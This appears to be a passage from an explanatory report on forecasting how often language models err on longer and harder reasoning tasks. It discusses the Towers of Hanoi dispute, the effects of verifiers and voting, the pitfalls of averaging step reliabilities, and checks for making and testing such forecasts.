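|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 10 | 180 |
| 3 | 894 | 19 | 87 |
| 10 | 895 | 45 | 60 |
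| 100 | 895 | 104 | 1 |

After three attempts, the model has solved almost everything it can. Further attempts mainly give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer to an impossible question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, three attempts are best.

Verifiers for long tasks must be very accurate. To cut the error rate from 1% of steps to one in a million, a verifier that accepts every right answer must accept at most about 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. By the rule of three, showing this would require testing the verifier on about 30,000 wrong answers without it accepting any, and those answers would have to resemble the mistakes the model actually makes.

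A less accurate check can still help when combined with voting. Suppose a check rejects 95% of the wrong answers and no right ones on the ten steps where the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Then 93% of the remaining votes are right. With a required lead of 3 votes, the chance of an error on each of these steps falls from 77% to about 0.04%, and the chance of getting all ten right is 99.6%. In the Towers of Hanoi, a few lines of code that tested whether a move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers at step 10,241.

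The improvement depends on which wrong answers the check misses. If it misses a random 5% of them, voting can correct those errors. But if the model's most common answer on one step is wrong and the check always accepts it, that answer will still win the vote.

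## What extrapolating to harder reasoning tasks requires

Before the full MAKER run, Meyerson and colleagues predicted from a sample of steps that gpt-4.1-mini would probably complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, and it did. Extrapolating the same way would have failed on Checkers Jumping, where voting always worked for GPT-5.2 with 14 checkers per side and never with 15. Extra moves in the Towers of Hanoi are much like the earlier ones, but a slightly larger board in Checkers Jumping can contain a step that the model usually gets wrong.

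### More questions, longer tasks and harder steps

Suppose an evaluator has tested a model that enters invoices in a ledger. The evaluator might want to make any of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More questions of the same kind | From 1,000 invoices to a million | Future invoices come from the same mix |
| Longer tasks made of the same steps | From ledgers of 50 invoices to ledgers of 5,000 | The error rate per step stays constant, or keeps changing as it did in the test |
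| Tasks with harder steps | From domestic invoices to ones with foreign tax rules | A known link between difficulty and error rate holds beyond the tested range |

The safest extrapolation is to more invoices of the same kind, because a random sample represents the rest. The exception is forecasting the worst invoice among very many, because extreme-value methods have to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution. Extrapolating to a longer ledger also requires a rule for how results change with length. If length is measured in human working time, short tasks must also resemble the start of long ones.

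A test that contains no harder steps cannot show how often a model gets them wrong, even with a large sample and a good length law. Suppose a model makes an error on 1 ordinary step in 10,000. It should complete 1,000 such steps without an error about 90% of the time. If the task also has one step of a new kind, which the model gets wrong half the time, the model will succeed only about 45% of the time.

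Pushkin and Abbé measured such a difference between the two puzzles. o4-mini got a few steps in Checkers Jumping wrong more often than not, but its error rate was at most 8% on every step of the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks.

The kinds of error also differed. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves. When it made an error on Checkers Jumping, it had usually chosen a correct move but written down the new position incorrectly. With 32 votes per step, its accuracy on whole steps was close to its accuracy when it only had to write down the new position. Testing only its choice of moves would have missed what limited its accuracy on this puzzle.

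### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which makes the best-known claim that reasoning fails beyond a certain difficulty. They tested thinking models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles: the Towers of Hanoi; Checkers Jumping; Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks; and River Crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat and only certain groups may be left together.

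Accuracy on each puzzle declined as the puzzle got larger and then fell to nearly zero. On the Towers of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

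Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. The comment began as a joke, and Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) nevertheless consider some of its objections legitimate.

The clearest problem was with River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the original experiment counted models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

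Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat for four, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three. A forecast that used the number of pairs as a measure of difficulty would therefore have been very poor.

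Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write the answer, or cut it short to avoid a long list. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. A limit of 64,000 tokens should therefore not matter until there are 13 disks, and Lawsen conceded that models failed well before that.

Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 of about 1,000 with ten. A model that only cut its answer short would have listed correct moves and stopped early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks, though they ran only ten trials per size. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens. Output limits were therefore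 not the main cause of failure at these sizes.

Lawsen reports that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, but ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Writing the program shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors build up while the model carries out a method it knows. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and makes the position more complicated, so the Apple experiment could not separate the two effects. Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and varied how many of the first moves they asked for. They labelled the disks in random order so models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still followed their formula.

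A constant error rate per move does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. If half of its eight-disk runs went wrong by move 50 and the risk per move was the same with five disks, it would have failed the five-disk puzzle about 35% of the time. It also completed more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so the risk depends on more than the number of moves already made.

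Bad luck in sampling doesn't fully explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 failed with eight disks at temperature zero, but with sampling it solved eight disks 18% of the time and failed with nine. This is compatible with Raju and Netrapalli's account, which implies that failures are systematic.

### What each account predicts for one more disk

Suppose a model solves the seven-disk puzzle half the time. The eight-disk puzzle takes just over twice as many moves. The table gives each account's forecast and a result that would count against it.

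| Account | Success with eight disks | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 25% | The error rate per move changes with length |
| Accumulating internal errors (gamma formula, q = 2 and α = 1) | 16% | Accuracy departs from the curve when only the number of moves changes |
| Collapse of reasoning | Near zero, if eight disks are past the threshold | The model can still carry out each move when asked separately |
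| Output limit | 50%, with failure only at 13 disks | Wrong moves appear long before the limit |

The objection about unsolvable puzzles does not apply to the Towers of Hanoi, which always has a solution. For River Crossing, it implies that every model, however capable, will fail with six pairs and a boat for three.

A sudden drop to zero can look like a collapse even when errors are independent. DeepSeek-R1's 18% success rate with eight disks implies about 3% with nine, and 25 runs at that rate would have a 43% chance of producing no successes. The samples were also too small to distinguish between the error-based explanations, because telling a 25% success rate from a 16% one takes about 165 runs.

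The collapse account is the hardest to test because it does not specify the threshold in advance, so whatever size a model fails at can be called the threshold afterwards. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of puzzles, partly combines the two views. It attributes a sharp collapse to local errors that compound once a task requires the model to keep track of more than it can.

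Accumulated errors best explain why models fail at the Towers of Hanoi, where each move stays fairly easy. They don't explain why models fail an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where the solver has to search for moves that break no rule. A model's success on 100 moves of the Towers of Hanoi therefore doesn't support a forecast of how it will do on River Crossing, even when that puzzle takes only 11 moves.

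### Tasks that are tedious but easy

Malek and colleagues tried to increase the amount of work in a task without making it harder for a person. They used programs to generate problems that involved counting words, evaluating logical formulas, following chains of statements and planning journeys. In one test, the model had to choose which of four sets of true and false values made a formula true. Deeper formulas had more parts to evaluate, but each part used the same few rules.

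On formulas with up to 16 different variables, OpenAI's o1 scored 100% at depth 4, 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12. Guessing would score 25%, so a model that worked out 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 35%. Malek and colleagues usually tested 20 problems per setting, and even 40 would be too few to distinguish a score of 35% from guessing.

The models sometimes changed their approach as problems got larger. They looked for quick ways to rule out options on logic problems, and in journey planning they tried a few routes and then declared the problem impossible. A length law fitted to short problems, where the model does the calculation, will not describe long ones where it guesses. Accuracy also depended on the names used in a problem. When asked to negate a formula at depth 12, o1 scored 75% when the names were single letters and 62% when they were random 20-character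 strings.

For several tasks, Malek and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of five runs succeeded. A model that fails half the time would score 97% by this measure. The scores for word counting, chains of statements and journeys therefore overstate how often a user who asks once would get a correct answer. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not apply to today's leading models.

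Making a problem easier for people can also make models do worse. The same study took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words to make each answer obvious. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the originals but only 74% of the easy versions, and o1 dropped from 87% to 60%. Models often repeated parts of the original solution. When the researchers rewrote some of the easy versions with the same logic in a different setting, every model did better than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzles. How hard people find two problems therefore doesn't always predict which one a model will fail.

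### Why averages can mislead a forecast

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) used error rates from simple tasks to predict how agents would do on well-known benchmarks. The study tested nine models on four artificial tasks. In three, the model received a series of instructions to update account balances, track a variable, or edit a string. In the fourth, it had to direct itself by following a hidden chain, using a tool that revealed one link at a time.

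The independent-step formula fitted better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The best-fitting of three simple curves can therefore still give the wrong error rate at each step.

Performance fell fastest on the self-directed task. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on a chain of two links (the paper's text says that eight were at or near that level). With 16 links, no model succeeded more than a third of the time.

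Mittal reports an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42% on an 8-step task, the length assumed for GAIA, and 24% on a 100-step task. These projections cannot come from compounding the average, because 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation, but the figures look like averages of separate projections for very different combinations of model and task.

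Suppose half the combinations have a step reliability of 99% and half have 23%. Their average is 61%.

| | 8 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with 99% reliability | 92% | 37% |
| Combinations with 23% reliability | practically zero | practically zero |
| Average of the two success rates | 46% | 18% |
| Average reliability, compounded | 2% | practically zero |

The averages of 46% and 18% are close to the published projections, but someone who uses one agent for one kind of task would see a success rate of 92% or almost zero, not 46%. Compounding the average reliability is even worse, because it predicts near-certain failure for agents that usually succeed.

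Averaging over the steps within a single task causes the opposite error. Suppose a model always gets 99 steps of a 100-step task right and always gets the other one wrong. Its average step reliability is 99%, which compounds to a 37% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is zero. An evaluator can avoid both errors by first multiplying the success rates of the individual steps for each model and task, then averaging the resulting forecasts if an overall figure is needed.

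The projections also assume that a step on a real benchmark is as hard as a step in these artificial tasks. The projected success rate is 33% for a 20-step task, the length assumed for τ-bench. Yao and colleagues had measured about 61% for gpt-4o on that benchmark's retail tasks. This does not refute the projection, because the models differ, but it shows why such forecasts need to be checked against actual results.

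A length law measured with one method of handling a run's history may also fail with another. On the tasks with a series of instructions, each doubling of length reduced the odds of success by 36% when the model saw the full history, and by 50% when it saw only recent turns and a carried-over summary. In Şenol's experiment, by contrast, a correct summary supplied by a program greatly improved accuracy.

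### Requirements for a forecast

Evaluators can take the following steps to reduce these risks when forecasting errors on harder tasks. Published studies have carried out most of these steps separately.

1. Fix a difficulty scale before looking at the results. Otherwise "harder" can come to mean whatever the model got wrong. Kwa and colleagues used human working time, which does not depend on the AI results.
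2. Test the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. Shojaee and colleagues did this for the Towers of Hanoi, because each number of disks has only one starting position and they ran each size 25 times.
3. Measure rare failures directly. Kim and colleagues did so down to a rate of 0.017%.
4. Classify failures by mechanism. Pushkin and Abbé separated errors in choosing a move from errors in carrying it out, and Serval scored three parts of each ledger entry.
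5. Fit several rival laws. Hou and colleagues compared four on the same results.
6. Predict results at harder levels that played no part in the fit, and give an interval for each prediction. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) withheld whole languages and predicted their scores, which tests the same skill but not for harder questions.
7. Report the predictions that failed. Raju and Netrapalli reported that their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and Serval reported two counter failures in a model for which it had predicted none.

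An evaluator has to check that a difficulty scale orders problems correctly for the model in question. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, compared human labels with difficulty estimates based on model performance. As they trained a small model on mathematics, the performance-based estimates became a worse guide to difficulty, while the human labels remained useful. But human labels can fail too, as the altered puzzles show, and Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different steps.

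The third step matters even when accuracy is high. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could follow simple chains of equivalent items. A version of DeepSeek-R1 erred less than 1% of the time, but its error rate still rose as the chains got longer. Rounding accuracy to the nearest percent could hide that trend.

A made-up example shows why mechanisms matter. Suppose a model makes careless slips on 0.1% of tasks at every difficulty level. It also makes planning errors on 0.001% of tasks at level 1, and that rate grows tenfold with each level.

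| Level | Slips | Planning errors | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |

An evaluator who extrapolated the total failure rate from levels 1 and 2 would forecast about 0.14% at level 5, but the true rate is 70 times higher. In 100,000 runs at each of those two levels, total failures would rise only from about 101 to 110, while planning errors would rise from about one to ten. Sorting the failures by type would reveal the rise in planning errors, although a count of one is too small to estimate its slope reliably. Sorting would not help if planning errors first appeared at level 3.

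The interval around a forecast has to include uncertainty about which length law is right, as well as chance variation in the data. An interval based on only one length law would be too narrow. No length law accounts for a new kind of hard step.

### How well forecasts have done

In each test, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* left out one language, fitted a statistical model to the others, and predicted scores on mathematics problems in the missing language. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and 6 points for a particular language model's score in that language. Some errors were far larger. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the forecast was 75%. Forecasts this inaccurate are of little use for rare errors, because even 3.2 points is 32 times the failure rate of a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

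Predicting difficulty from a description of a task is less reliable. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried this on 17 benchmarks. Length alone had a rank correlation with difficulty of only about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The study concludes that task features can help rank new tasks in a benchmark that models have already attempted, but that this carries over poorly to a new benchmark.

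Training experiments give another reason for caution. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Training helped less as the gap between the levels grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions. The experiments tested learning rather than forecasting, but they suggest that easy and hard questions depend on partly different abilities.

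Mittal's published results for the self-directed task allow a simple test of forecasts for longer tasks. Under the independent-step model, the success rate with 16 links should be the square of the rate with 8. The table applies this to the three models that did best with 8 links.

| Model | Measured with 8 links | Forecast for 16 links | Measured with 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
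| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |

All three forecasts were too high, by 18 to 63 percentage points. The published percentages suggest about 15 runs at each length, so chance could explain the miss for DeepSeek-V3 but not for the other two models. Qwen2.5-72B had succeeded every time with two and four links, so its short runs showed no sign of the later failures. The forecasts failed even though the tool and the type of step stayed the same and the task was only twice as long.

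Checking a forecast of rare errors takes many runs. Suppose an evaluator predicts a failure rate of 0.1% at the next difficulty level, with an interval from 0.05% to 0.2%. A test of 10,000 runs should then produce about 5 to 20 failures, with a few more or fewer possible by chance. Forty failures would show that the forecast was wrong. A test of only 100 runs would probably produce no failures whether the true rate was 0.1% or 0.4%.
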